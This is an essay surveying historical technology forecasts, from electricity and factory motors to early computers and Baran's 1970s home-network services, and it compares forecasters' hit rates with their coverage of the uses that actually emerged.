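A forecaster can also be right that a technology will be useful and wrong about how. In *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, Elton (1991) reviewed 25 years of mostly disappointing attempts to sell new communication services, and thought the main difficulty was understanding what users needed. In the late 1970s, for example, technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine easily because it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text. Office workers cared more about whether the machines were compatible and easy to learn, and the fax spread first.

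Companies had taken up video conferencing by 1991, but only after years of disappointment. Its promoters had misjudged it in a different way. They expected it to replace business trips, so they counted the meetings people were already travelling to. Elton argues that much of its value lay in meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without some of the key people, or not at all. Laboratory experiments had also shown that seeing the other people added less to a meeting than the promoters assumed, but by then companies had committed a great deal of money, and few of them paid attention. In 1991 audio conferencing still earned more than video.

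Elton's most useful distinction is between services that carry what users say to each other and services that deliver material produced by others. Forecasters have repeatedly put services in the wrong category. Some people first thought of the telephone as a way to relay sermons and concerts, and of television as a way for two people to talk. Companies designed videotex, an early system for reading information on a screen at home, to deliver published material, and then found that messages between users were very important. The videotex example counts against the view that forecasters foresee many uses, at least for those companies. But a 1982 report, which Pew Research Center later revisited, listed messaging among the uses of videotex, along with shopping and finding information.

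Some people forecast the telephone's uses better than the sermons and concerts suggest. In 1976, Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, reviewed forecasts about the telephone made between 1876 and the Second World War to see which were good and how they were made. In 1878, two years after the patent whose title Rosenberg found misleading, Bell correctly told investors that wires could connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and that lines between cities would let people talk across the country. Pool thought the best forecasts came from people such as Bell and his business partners, who had to consider both what the equipment could do and what customers would pay for. These correspond roughly to the technical and entrepreneurial knowledge that Bresnahan distinguishes. Wise's finding that expertise hardly helps may therefore reflect the kind of expertise he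 measured.

### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

The sharpest recent disagreement about hit rates is over people who predict the future in public. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked whether a poor record was a good reason to dismiss long-range arguments about AI. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had the firm Arb Research score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

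Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). It also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The figures for economy and culture and the last column below can be worked out from those totals.

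| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about economy and culture | Right overall | Right overall if ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 23 of 52 (44%) | 23 of 66 (35%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 129 of 325 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 19 of 60 (32%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

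Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke all did better on technology than on its interaction with the economy and culture, as Wise's forecasters had. Some of their correct predictions were about uses. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Heinlein poor and Clarke somewhere in between, and he called their overall record "fine".

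Luu judged a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, much more harshly. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, Dixon was the most accurate, at 10 per cent. Kurzweil had 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3. Several others were too vague to score. The common faults were knowing little about the subject, applying one big idea to everything, and assuming that exponential growth would continue.

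Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a prediction. Luu reads each one strictly as written and leaves out statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong. Arb had scored some of these as right, including a passage on computers in professional sport that consists mostly of questions. Luu also objects that Karnofsky drops near misses from the calculation rather than counting them as misses. Counting them would lower the scores by 3 to 9 percentage points, as the last column of the table shows, and Luu accepts that the three writers would still do considerably better than the futurists.

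Kurzweil is the only person both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and they read the same data differently. Volunteers, many of them readers of the web forum LessWrong, had rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52 per cent of the ratings were flatly "false", and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects to adding up the ratings, because volunteers could skip any prediction, and instead averages the ratings for each one. Only 3 of the 105 then come out as true. Luu's objection is good, but averaging pulls every score towards the middle of the scale, and only 32 predictions, or 30 per cent, come out as flatly false.

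Luu did find people with good forecasting records, including the programmer Steve Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, and credits their detailed knowledge of the industry. This seems to contradict Wise, but Luu chose them from memory, knowing they had done well, and Yegge mostly looked only five to ten years ahead. The evidence that expertise helps is therefore weaker than the evidence against the futurists.

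The dispute matters less to the question of uses than its tone suggests. Even if Luu is right about every score, a low hit rate shows that many of the futurists' predictions failed, which is not evidence that they overlooked what did happen.

### What a hit rate leaves out

All of these researchers measured the hit rate rather than coverage. For example, Robert Noyce of Intel said in 1973 that the potential applications of microcomputers were "almost unlimited". Schnaars includes this remark among the computer industry's successful predictions, and it was correct, although Noyce had not named any applications.

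Evans (2017), in *Asking the wrong questions*, argues that when technology changes fundamentally, people mostly "make predictions about the wrong things". In 1950s science fiction, passengers queue to buy paper tickets for interstellar liners. Someone scoring such a story as a forecast would mark the liners as wrong but have nowhere to record its failure to predict electronic tickets.

The wording of a survey can produce the same gap. Evans's essay discusses a 1964 forecasting study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to the National Academies, RAND asked participants to list breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Participants therefore had little reason to mention uses that weren't urgently needed, such as music for joggers.

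No study appears to have measured coverage for a general-purpose technology over several decades. The nearest attempts are in medicine. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) revisited forecasts that expert panels had made in 2001 about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The panels had estimated the chance that various innovations would be in widespread use within 20 years. New panels, with some of the original members, judged 15 of the 17 forecasts to be close to correct or at least in the right direction. The new panels also looked for important innovations that the first panels had missed, and found three.

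Many of the correct forecasts were correct because the experts had expected little, so these numbers don't show coverage of 15 out of 18. The Alzheimer's panel considered five innovations and gave none of them more than a 40 per cent chance. None was on course to arrive in time, so all five forecasts counted as at least roughly right. The one innovation that did arrive, brain scans that show the plaques and tangles of the disease, was missing from the list. The panel's hit rate was five out of five and the judges gave its forecast a B+, but its coverage was zero out of one.

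In the heart-disease results, the number of missed innovations depends on how one decides which innovations mattered. Panel members proposed 11 that the 2001 forecast might have missed, and Shekelle and Goldman required a two-thirds majority to count each one as missed. Only two passed, replacing heart valves through a catheter and a pacemaker treatment called cardiac resynchronisation. Three more, including stents that release drugs, came close, so a slightly lower threshold could have raised the number from two to five.

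*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) gives the clearest numerical contrast between coverage and hit rate. It evaluates a British centre that warned the health service about new technologies likely to have a large impact. The centre had predicted an impact for 71 per cent of the technologies that experts later thought had made one (its coverage), but its hit rate was only 14 per cent, or about six false alarms for every correct warning. The coverage figure is very uncertain, with a range of 36 to 92 per cent, roughly what one would expect if the centre had caught five technologies out of seven. The experts were also looking back only three to five years, at technologies that were probably already in development when the centre made its predictions, so the 71 per cent does not show how well the centre would foresee inventions that nobody has yet begun.

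## Forecasts of the uses of electricity, 1880 to 1940

Engineers, journalists and novelists wrote about an electrical future for decades before most households had electricity. In Jules Verne's 1870 novel, Captain Nemo lights, heats and drives the submarine *Nautilus* by electricity. In *Electrical futures past*, a history of this writing, Gooday (2005) argues that much of it was also advertising, in which people selling lamps and generators borrowed from the novelists to make customers want their products.

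### Forecasts from people with something to sell

In October 1878 Edison announced that he had an electric lamp soft enough for the home. Until then the only electric light was the arc lamp, which was too harsh for use anywhere but streets and other outdoor places. Gas shares fell sharply, but two years later Edison still had no reliable lamp, and he asked the public for patience in his article "The success of the electric light". The light went on sale in 1882, at a much higher price than gas. That year St George Lane-Fox, a British inventor with patents of his own, told a London audience that electricity would eventually light their homes for "probably" a twelfth of the cost of gas. He also heated water in an electric pot to show them that lighting was only the first use of electricity.

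Edison's company also needed customers to think beyond lighting. In a magazine article around 1890, its senior electrician, A. E. Kennelly, listed burglar alarms, temperature control, accurate clocks, carpet sweepers, coffee urns and a small train to carry dishes along the dining table. Park Benjamin, a New York inventor, was bolder. He predicted electric cooking, welding and wireless messages, but also trains running at 300 miles an hour, glowing wallpaper, and a telegraph that would transmit tastes and smells so that doctors could diagnose distant patients.

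William Crookes, a chemist and in 1891 the president of Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers, made the most exact forecast of the period. In *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, Crookes (1892) described wireless telegraphy four years before Marconi applied for a patent on it. He wrote that inventors still had to find a simpler source of waves of any chosen length, a receiver that would respond only to that length, and a way to aim the waves. Two friends could then tune their instruments to a wavelength of, say, fifty yards and exchange messages in Morse code. The forecast easily passes Bresnahan's test, because it was specific enough for somebody to invest in.

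Crookes, like Marconi later, had private messages in mind. He worried that radio waves would spread in every direction and anyone within range could pick them up, and he suggested aiming, tuning and coding as remedies. Broadcasters later built an industry on sending the same signal to everyone within range.

He also hoped that electric currents would make crops grow faster and kill the insects and fungi that cost British farmers an estimated £12 million a year. He wanted electricity to purify sewage, sterilise drinking water and clear London's fogs, and he set engineers the goal of "nothing less than the control of the weather", with rain at night and sunshine by day. Of all the uses he proposed, only wireless telegraphy had become a major one by 1940.

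William Stead, the editor of the *Review of Reviews*, mocked Crookes's article for its forecast about the weather, and Gooday reports that Crookes avoided such speculation afterwards. If other scientists did the same, the published forecasts leave out some of what well-informed people privately imagined.

### Forecasts for the new century

Forecasts from around 1900 listed more uses. For *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, published in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, Watkins (1900) asked scientists at leading American institutions what would happen in their own fields by 2001. They expected electric trains, cooled houses and railway carriages, colour photographs sent by wire, and electricity from every suitable river. They also expected vegetable gardens warmed by underground electric wires, and electric ships crossing the Atlantic in two days.

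Watkins came close to predicting broadcasting. He says in one item that wireless telephones will span the world, and in the next that people will hear grand opera at home by telephone, but he did not combine the two. Readers already knew the idea of sending entertainment into houses from fiction. John Macnie had described "music on tap" in *The Diothas* (1883), a novel set more than seven thousand years in the future, and Edward Bellamy's popular *Looking Backward* (1888) added sermons by telephone. Early telephone companies had also relayed operas to subscribers. So by 1900 readers could find both parts of broadcasting, wireless transmission and programmes for a large audience, but apparently nobody had combined them.

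Watkins made a similar mistake about kitchens. He predicted electric stoves, coffee-grinders, egg-beaters and dishwashers, but not that households would own them. He placed them in central "laboratories" that would deliver cooked meals by pneumatic tube or motor wagon and collect the dirty plates. He thought bulk buying would make a private cook an extravagance.

In *Twentieth Century Inventions*, Sutherland (1901), a journalist who had written about technology for twenty years, expected homes to have electric ovens, heated wall panels and ceiling fans. He also expected a "very large trade" in household cooling apparatus for hot climates. He described a dial telephone whose pointer would send a pulse down the line for each number it passed, moving a matching pointer at the exchange. He recognized that cheap household fans depended on a complementary invention, a better small motor, because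 the small motors of the day were poorly suited to the alternating current that most lighting companies supplied. He thought somebody would invent one before long.

Sutherland said he took most of his forecasts from inventions already being tried. He thought it extremely likely that most of the ideas that would move industry in the next hundred years had "already been indicated, more or less clearly". This is an early statement of the view that forecasters foresee most uses, but in the same book he says that many good inventions had failed for want of "accessory circumstances", which is close to Rosenberg's point about complements. He also thought experts made mistakes because they knew their own trade too well to look outside it. Bicycle makers had laughed at the air-filled tyre, while railwaymen, who knew what compressed air could do in a brake, were less inclined to laugh.

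The table compares these forecasts with seven uses that became important by 1940 and one change in how factories used electricity. "Early" means that someone named the use before it was an ordinary business.

| Use | Forecasters who named it | Early, late or not found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | Verne, Edison, Lane-Fox | Early |
| Traction (trams and trains) | Macnie, Benjamin, Watkins | Early |
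| Electrochemistry | Elihu Thomson, Sutherland | Late |
| Factory motors | Macnie, James Gordon | Early |
| Household appliances | Lane-Fox, Kennelly, Watkins, Sutherland | Early |
| Refrigeration and cooling | Watkins, Sutherland | Early for cooled rooms, late for shipping, not found for a refrigerator in the kitchen |
| Broadcasting | Macnie, Bellamy, Watkins | Early over telephone wires, not found for radio |
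| New factory layouts | Nobody | Not found |

Electrochemistry, the use of electric current to make or separate chemicals and metals, is the one clear case of a late forecast. In *Future Electrical Development* (1892), the inventor Elihu Thomson predicted that aluminium would be extracted cheaply, but companies were already making it with electricity by then. The industry developed so soon after electricity became cheap, as Rosenberg noted, that forecasters had little time to predict it.

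On a generous count, the forecasters had named all seven uses by 1901, or 100 per cent. A stricter reader might reject electrochemistry because it was late, refrigeration because no forecaster placed the machine in a kitchen, and broadcasting because the programmes came by wire. That leaves four of the seven, or 57 per cent. Adding factory layout as an eighth item lowers the two figures to 88 and 50 per cent. Dividing household appliances more finely would change them again.

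The same texts contain many uses that never amounted to much. Growing crops by electricity is the most striking, because Crookes, Thomson and Watkins all suggested it. They had probably read about the same promising experiments, though they may have had separate reasons for the same mistake. Agreement among forecasters was therefore not a good sign that a use would become common.

### How factories changed over to electric motors

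Macnie imagined electrically powered industry in 1883, and factory owners eventually bought millions of motors. But most of the benefit came from rearranging the factory, which took about forty years. The economic historians Warren Devine (1983) and Paul David (1990) explained why.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft, usually fixed below the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines. According to History News Network's account of David's paper, the belts all ran at the same speed, and owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it, because a long shaft wasted power through friction. A furniture maker might have to carry a table leg up and down several flights of stairs because the saw, the lathe and the sander stood where the shafts could reach them. Running a single machine after hours meant running the engine and all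 the shafts.

Factory owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. They no longer needed a boiler on the premises, but work moved through the building as before. The next step was group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Owners could then arrange the groups more conveniently and stop one while the others ran.

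With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, and wires replaced the shafts. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a web summary of David's paper, this had three benefits. Buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. Factories could spread over a single storey because carrying power farther no longer wasted much of it. And managers could arrange machines in the order they were used, and move them when the product changed. The furniture maker could now put the saw, the lathe and the sander in a row.

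Electric motors drove only a few per cent of factory machinery in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public generating stations. According to Rosenberg, 25 per cent of American factories used electric power in 1910 and 75 per cent in 1930. The 1899 figure is for machinery rather than factories, so it isn't directly comparable with the later ones. Measured productivity did not rise much until the 1920s. Somebody who looked at business results in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that electricity was useful mainly for lighting.

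None of the forecasters in the table seems to have predicted the new layout. James Gordon, a British electrical engineer, came nearest in 1892 when he wrote that "unlimited power will be available at every man's hand". This is a fair description of unit drive, but he concluded that most manual labour would become unnecessary and said nothing about moving the machines. Sutherland wrote at length about where factories would go. He expected aluminium works to move next to waterfalls, makers of bulky goods to stay near ports, and high-voltage cables to save the existing industrial cities by bringing them power from up to 100 miles away. He also understood that a fan or a lift could have its own small motor, but he evidently did not ask what would happen if every machine in a workshop had one.

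Some engineer must have thought of the single-storey electric factory a few years before anybody built one. The idea may well have appeared in trade journals that general forecasters did not read. Rearranging a factory is also an unusual kind of complementary invention, because nobody had to discover anything. Managers and architects had always placed machines near the engine, and they had to notice that the reason for doing so was gone.

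The forty-year delay is limited evidence of poor foresight, because it reflects both ignorance and sensible patience, and we cannot separate the two using adoption figures. David found that the earliest adopters were mostly new industries building their first plants, such as makers of tobacco products, fabricated metals, transport equipment and electrical machinery. Older industries waited for their buildings to wear out. In 1905, an owner who fully understood unit drive could still have been right to keep a sound four-storey mill. But Rosenberg says that firms needed decades of experiment to learn how to use electric power, which would have been unnecessary if they had known the best layout from the start.

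The episode shows that forecasters can correctly predict what people will use a technology for and still miss the source of most of the gain. Macnie could have correctly told any mill owner in 1883 that electric motors would drive factory machines. The owner would have bought a big motor, connected it to the old shaft and seen little benefit.

### Housework and women's jobs

Many forecasters thought electricity would do the housework. In Macnie's novel, machines have made servants unnecessary, and men and women work three hours a day. Watkins predicted that his readers would have no stove to light or dishes to wash.

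The novelist H. G. Wells went into more detail in his 1901 book *Anticipations*. His house of the future has walls warmed from a power station, air ducts that catch the dust, windows that wash themselves at the turn of a tap, and a small electric range with a thermometer. He expected a middle-class couple to have no servant, both because they would not need one and because women would no longer accept the position.

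Wells was largely right that electric appliances would arrive and that live-in servants would disappear from most middle-class homes. But according to The Wilson Quarterly, it apparently never occurred to him that women might one day go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men. He could have inferred this from his other forecasts, which included fewer children, less housework, better schooling and a general refusal to work as servants. Instead, he assumed the time saved would go to leisure, and imagined the childless wife as idle and fond of spending her husband's money. The women he pictured in professional work were mainly schoolmistresses who had turned down marriage.

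Wells understood electricity quite well. His mistake was mainly to assume that marriage would stay as he knew it while the house changed. A reader in 1940 might not have noticed, because most of the rise in married women's employment came later, but Wells was describing the world of about 2000.

Watkins predicted that callers would reach any number by an automatic signal, without help from a "hello girl", as people called the women who connected calls by hand. He did not mention that this would eliminate the women's job, and presented the change purely as a convenience for the caller. Sutherland's dial telephone would also eliminate the job, and he too was interested in the subscriber.

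It is harder to say whether electricity reduced total housework. Gooday concludes that electrification did not bring the prosperity, equality and reduced labour that Macnie and Bellamy had promised. However, he gives no figures for hours of housework, and a machine can save time on each shirt while the family starts to expect a clean one every day. The forecasters named the machines correctly, but their prediction of leisure depended on how people would respond to them, and Wise found that kind of prediction to be less accurate.

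### Harms that forecasters named and missed

Because so many of these writers had electricity to sell, their forecasts systematically favor its benefits. They did mention dangers, though usually as problems for engineers to solve. Crookes warned that high-voltage current had already killed too many clever electricians. He also raised the risk of eavesdropping on wireless messages, but thought the number of possible wavelengths would prevent it. Sutherland predicted that unscrupulous companies would transmit radio waves at random to ruin a rival's service. He suggested coded signals as a remedy, but preferred control by public authorities.

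Wells was much gloomier, though mostly about society. He expected machinery to leave a large class of people whom nobody would employ, and he expected wars, which the side with better technology would win. Watkins's scientists described air-ships bombing cities from behind artificial smoke. Sutherland dismissed such attacks as "mere fairy tales" and flying machines as toys. He correctly saw that lifting goods into the air takes a lot of power, and he assumed that nobody would think that power worth paying for.

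The most important harm the forecasters missed may be emissions from power stations. Watkins expected coal to become scarce and expensive, so that rivers and tides would supply the electricity for heating and cooking. He also expected trains and houses to produce no smoke, and was nearly right. But utilities burned enormous quantities of coal to generate electricity, which moved much of the smoke from household chimneys to power stations and added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Crookes complained of the steam engine's smoke and ashes and hoped for a cheaper source of electricity, but did not consider what would happen if nobody found one. Nobody in this group, even among those who imagined opera transmitted by wire, seems to have expected governments to use broadcasting for propaganda, which was common by the 1930s.

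### What the surviving forecasts can support

Modern readers know Watkins partly because his predictions turned out well. The Saturday Evening Post (2011), for which he also wrote, notes that most such forecasts are "promptly forgotten" and says he deserves to be remembered. The scientists he consulted also predicted seedless melons and the end of the letter X, and fewer people would reprint their predictions if those had been the only ones. Admirers have also helped Wells's reputation. The Wilson Quarterly reports a count by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, who judged about 80 per cent of the predictions in *Anticipations* at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". Crabtree set his own standard for accuracy and published the count in *The Futurist*, a forecasting magazine. Fewer than half of the predictions in Wise's much wider American set had come true.

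Most of the forecasts above also date from 1870 to 1901, and few come from the later decades, when factories and homes filled with motors. Wang's *Technological predictions* discusses a collection from *Popular Mechanics* that includes some forecasts from that later period. In 1926 scientists hoped to make food from coal, and in 1938 radio experts thought that only technical details remained to be solved before a machine could receive the newspaper at home each morning. Wang's impression is that most of the predictions made before 1950 came true, but he warns that the collection is a picture book with no systematic method.

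These biases affect the hit rate more than coverage. Forecasts that survive because they were right raise the apparent hit rate, and nobody can correct for the thousands that were forgotten. For coverage, one surviving text is enough to show that somebody named a use. The seven entries in the table are therefore fairly secure, though they depend on how strictly one reads the forecasts.

"Not found" is a much weaker result, because other forecasts from the period survive, such as *A Hundred Years Hence: The Expectations of an Optimist* (1905), as do long runs of engineering journals. A single article from the 1880s describing a one-storey factory with a motor on every machine would change that entry in the table, though it would not show that mill owners had read the article.

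## Forecasts of computers and home networks, 1945 to 2000

Collections of bad predictions often include two remarks about early computers. Howard Aiken, who designed some of the first large automatic calculators at Harvard, was talking about how to design computers, not what to use them for, when he made a remark that seems to deny that a computer could ever prepare a department store's bills. The other remark, that the whole world would buy about five computers, is attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, but nobody has found good evidence that he made it.

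### Aiken, Watson and a handful of computers

Aiken said in a lecture that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with a machine for department-store billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered". *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) dates the remark to 1955, while *Bessie*, a chapter of Paul Ceruzzi's history *Reckoners*, dates it to 1956.

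Copeland (2004), in *Unfair to Aiken*, argues that people who quote the line often overlook its context and wrongly conclude that Aiken did not know one computer could run any program. Aiken's practical point was that a machine designed for scientists would suit a business badly, because scientists do complicated calculations on small amounts of data, whereas businesses do simple ones on large amounts. One of Cook's readers adds that by 1956 a British business computer called LEO had been doing work much like a store's billing for years, and that IBM sold one model for science and another for business.

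Aiken was wrong about the design, since IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, served both kinds of customer. But he already knew that businesses would use computers, so his remark is poor evidence that he failed to imagine their uses.

Aiken is also reputed to have thought that a few computers would be enough for the whole United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that he did once say one or two would be enough, but he was referring only to one special kind of work.

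The evidence for the Watson remark is even weaker. It is usually dated to 1943, but a biography by the IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal". Kevin Maney, a biographer of Watson, could not find it in any speech or document. Shapiro, the editor of a dictionary of quotations, reports in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest source he found was a 1981 book of misguided predictions. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* printed a similar story in 1965, more than twenty years after Watson supposedly made the remark.

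IBM's explanation is that somebody garbled a speech Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to stockholders in April 1953. He said IBM had shown the plans for its 701 computer to about 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. The machine rented for between $12,000 and $18,000 a month. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM had doubled the rent after its costs rose, and the younger Watson was amazed that customers still paid it. IBM did underestimate demand, but only for one model among a few likely customers, and it found out within months.

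Two British scientists thought the country might need only a few computers. Sir Charles Darwin, the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote in 1946 that one machine might be enough for the whole country. In 1950 the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree counted three, at Cambridge, Manchester and Darwin's laboratory. He supposed there ought to be one in Scotland, "but that's about all", according to the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*.

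Rosenberg defends Watson on the grounds that the first computers were too bulky and unreliable to find many buyers, and this defence also fits Darwin and Hartree. It is a weaker defence of the belief, which Rosenberg says was common in 1949, that computers would be useful only for fast calculation in a few scientific and data-processing settings. By 1950 engineers were already describing machines that would tally airline reservations, control airport traffic and keep inventories. Although Hartree thought Britain needed only four computers, he contributed enough to LEO, the first computer built for business, that its makers later named their headquarters after him.

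Some sceptics also doubted that computers would spread because they expected a shortage of programmers. A speaker interviewed by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, recalled that programmers had to know every detail of a business problem as well as how the machine's memory and signals worked. People thought so few would have both kinds of knowledge that mass-produced computers would stand idle. Computers still lacked a complementary invention, programming languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL, which from the late 1950s let people write programs without thinking about the circuits.

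### Baran's thirty services

By 1970 the better-informed forecasters were asking what a household might do with a link to a distant computer. Paul Baran, an American engineer, had helped invent packet switching, which the internet still uses to send messages in small blocks. He also co-founded the Institute for the Future, the research organisation whose Picturephone forecast was very inaccurate.

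In 1970, Baran ran a questionnaire survey on the likely market for two-way broadband services to the home. His published account, *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), considers thirty services in detail and forecasts that the industry would start in about 1980 and build up to $20 billion a year. According to *Forecasting the Internet*, IFTF's tribute to Baran, the descriptions of the services had already appeared in a 1971 report that came out of work for the US Defense Department's research agency. A Heritage Foundation paper reprints thirty descriptions whose wording matches his.

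Many of the forecasts resemble descriptions of present-day websites. Shoppers would look at goods on a screen and ask about price and delivery time. Diners would search for a type of restaurant, such as Japanese, see the menu and prices, and reserve a table. Households would bank, book travel, check the weather, take courses for credit and choose from a library of "all plays and movies". The "dedicated newspaper" would contain only what its reader had asked for. Managers with routine jobs would work from home by video, and a patient could leave a doctor a recording that showed a rash.

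Some of the services Baran expected from 1980 took much longer to arrive. He described a computer that would take part in a meeting as a partner, answering factual questions and extending trends, and another that would estimate a client's chances of winning a lawsuit. In the early 1980s even the simpler services were mostly trials. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is your newspaper out of date?* reported about 80 experiments around the world and said analysts expected such services to spread across the United States by the end of the decade.

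Baran also got the form of several services wrong, much as AT&T had with the Picturephone. He expected letters to arrive at home by fax and the general newspaper to be printed in time for breakfast. He thought a remote secretary would type the letters that people dictated at home.

In Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971*, a research director at the institute called Baran's list "delightfully prophetic". He was praising his own institute's co-founder, but some readers agreed, and one scored the list "30 of 30", a generous hit rate. Other readers came closer to measuring coverage when they began listing what Baran had left out, including pornography, captioned pictures of cats, and everything that ordinary people make and post for strangers.

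Nearly all of Baran's services already existed in 1970 in some other form, such as the bank branch, the library, the correspondence school or the travel agency. He described the consumer advice service as the "equivalent of Consumer Reports", a magazine that tests products, and said fares and tickets would come "as provided by travel agencies now but more comprehensive and faster". So many of his forecasts probably came true because he asked which existing services a wire could carry, but that method could not have produced a use with no earlier equivalent.

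Forecasters had evidence for working this way. Baer (1978), in *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s*, a paper for RAND, found that over the previous 13 years companies had mostly used new technology to improve existing communication services. Transoceanic satellite television was one of the few new services. Baer also thought a new technology typically took 20 years or more to go from commercial introduction to full use in telecommunications, so the important systems of the 1980s must already exist in laboratories.

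The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the pattern would last. The cost of processing and storing information had been falling by a factor of three roughly every two years, so a few hundred dollars in 1978 bought computing power that would have cost several million in the mid-1950s. Baer extended these trends into the 1980s and expected cheap speech recognition to bring "as yet unforeseen uses". He allowed more openly than Baran had for uses he could not name.

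### The 1982 report on videotex

In 1982 the Institute for the Future published a book-length study by Tydeman, Lipinski and their colleagues for the US National Science Foundation. It covered videotex, whose home terminals could both send and receive information, and teletext, which was one-way. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* compares the study's forecasts for 1998 with what happened.

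The researchers foresaw programmers, data analysts and other people who produce information working from home at hours they chose. They expected that news services would send households only the topics they cared about, and would no longer have to present information "in an objective fashion". Music and video would arrive on demand, and home banking would make branches less important and favour large national banks. The terminals would also carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what residents liked and did.

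A *New York Times* story, which Pleasant (1982) reproduced for an electronic mailing list in *HUMAN-NETS Digest V5 #73*, reported a forecast that 40 per cent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. The forecast's main technical assumption was wrong, because videotex never caught on in the United States. Pew blames slow speeds and the lack of common standards. But about a quarter of Americans were online in 1998, so if one lets the internet stand in for videotex, the forecast was roughly right about how many people would have such a service.

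The political forecasts were much less accurate. The researchers predicted that households would regularly settle routine public questions by electronic referendum, and that voters would use videotex to assemble "their own electronic slates" of candidates, perhaps hundreds of them, which might end the two-party system. People did use the internet to organise politically, as the researchers foresaw, but the researchers also assumed that this new ability would displace an old institution. Most American elections still have a single winner, which favours two large parties however voters communicate.

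The forecasters made similar guesses about families and factories. They thought elderly people might earn money at home terminals and so become more welcome in their children's houses, which would revive the extended family. Shoppers would order exactly what they wanted and so control manufacturing directly. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reports that the study's forecasts for education included a job market in which employers would want generalists, because computers would do much of the work specialists had trained for. These social predictions depend on long chains of cause and effect, and they have been less accurate than the list of services, which is consistent with Wise's finding about predictions of effects.

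Lauren Weinstein, a computer engineer in Los Angeles, answered on the mailing list two days after the newspaper story. He pointed out that most homes would still lack the service if 40 per cent had it. Many of the trials had been free, so they showed little about what people would pay for. In Britain, where the Post Office had been selling videotex since 1979, most of the customers were businesses. Subscribers to an interactive cable system in Columbus, Ohio, mostly wanted to watch films and sport.

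Weinstein's technical details also suggest why forecasters thought of the household mainly as an audience. The typical system sent 1,200 bits a second to the home and accepted only 150. At about ten bits per character, the network could fill a screen of 24 lines and 40 columns in eight seconds, but the household would have needed more than a minute to send the same page back. People could order groceries over such a line but could hardly have published anything on it.

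### A worked example of coverage

Baran's list and the 1982 study allow a rough estimate of the share of home network uses that forecasters anticipated. The table lists sixteen common uses of the internet, excluding mobile apps and other uses that depend on carrying a phone. "Partly" means that a forecast describes something close to the use but omits an essential feature. The sixteen uses were chosen with hindsight rather than taken from a survey. The entries for 1982 rely on accounts of the study by Pew, the *Times* and Walton, so the full study may well name more uses.

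| Use | Baran's list, 1971 | The institute's study, 1982 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail and messages | Yes | Yes |
| Video calls | Yes | Not found |
| News | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping | Yes | Yes |
| Banking and payments | Yes | Yes |
| Films on demand | Yes | Yes |
| Music on demand | Not found | Yes |
| Paid work from home | Yes | Yes |
| Courses and tutoring | Yes | Yes |
| Booking travel and restaurants | Yes | Not found |
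| Search engines | Partly | Partly |
| Social networks | Not found | Partly |
| Second-hand sales between strangers | Not found | Partly |
| Games | Not found | Not found |
| Amateur video | Not found | Not found |
| Open-source collaboration | Not found | Not found |

Together, the two forecasts clearly name ten of the sixteen uses, or 63 per cent. Counting the three partial matches raises the total to thirteen, or 81 per cent. Baran alone clearly names nine, or 56 per cent.

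A third forecaster, Baer, mentions that Warner Cable was testing a five-button home terminal for pay television, alarms, shopping and "some simple interactive games". If that counts as naming games, coverage on the generous reading rises further, to 14 out of 16, or 88 per cent, and only amateur video and open-source collaboration remain unnamed.

The breadth of the categories matters at least as much. If social networks belong with mail and video calls under "talking to people", amateur video with films and music, and second-hand sales with shopping and booking, the sixteen uses become ten. The two forecasts include seven of them, or 70 per cent, without counting partial matches.

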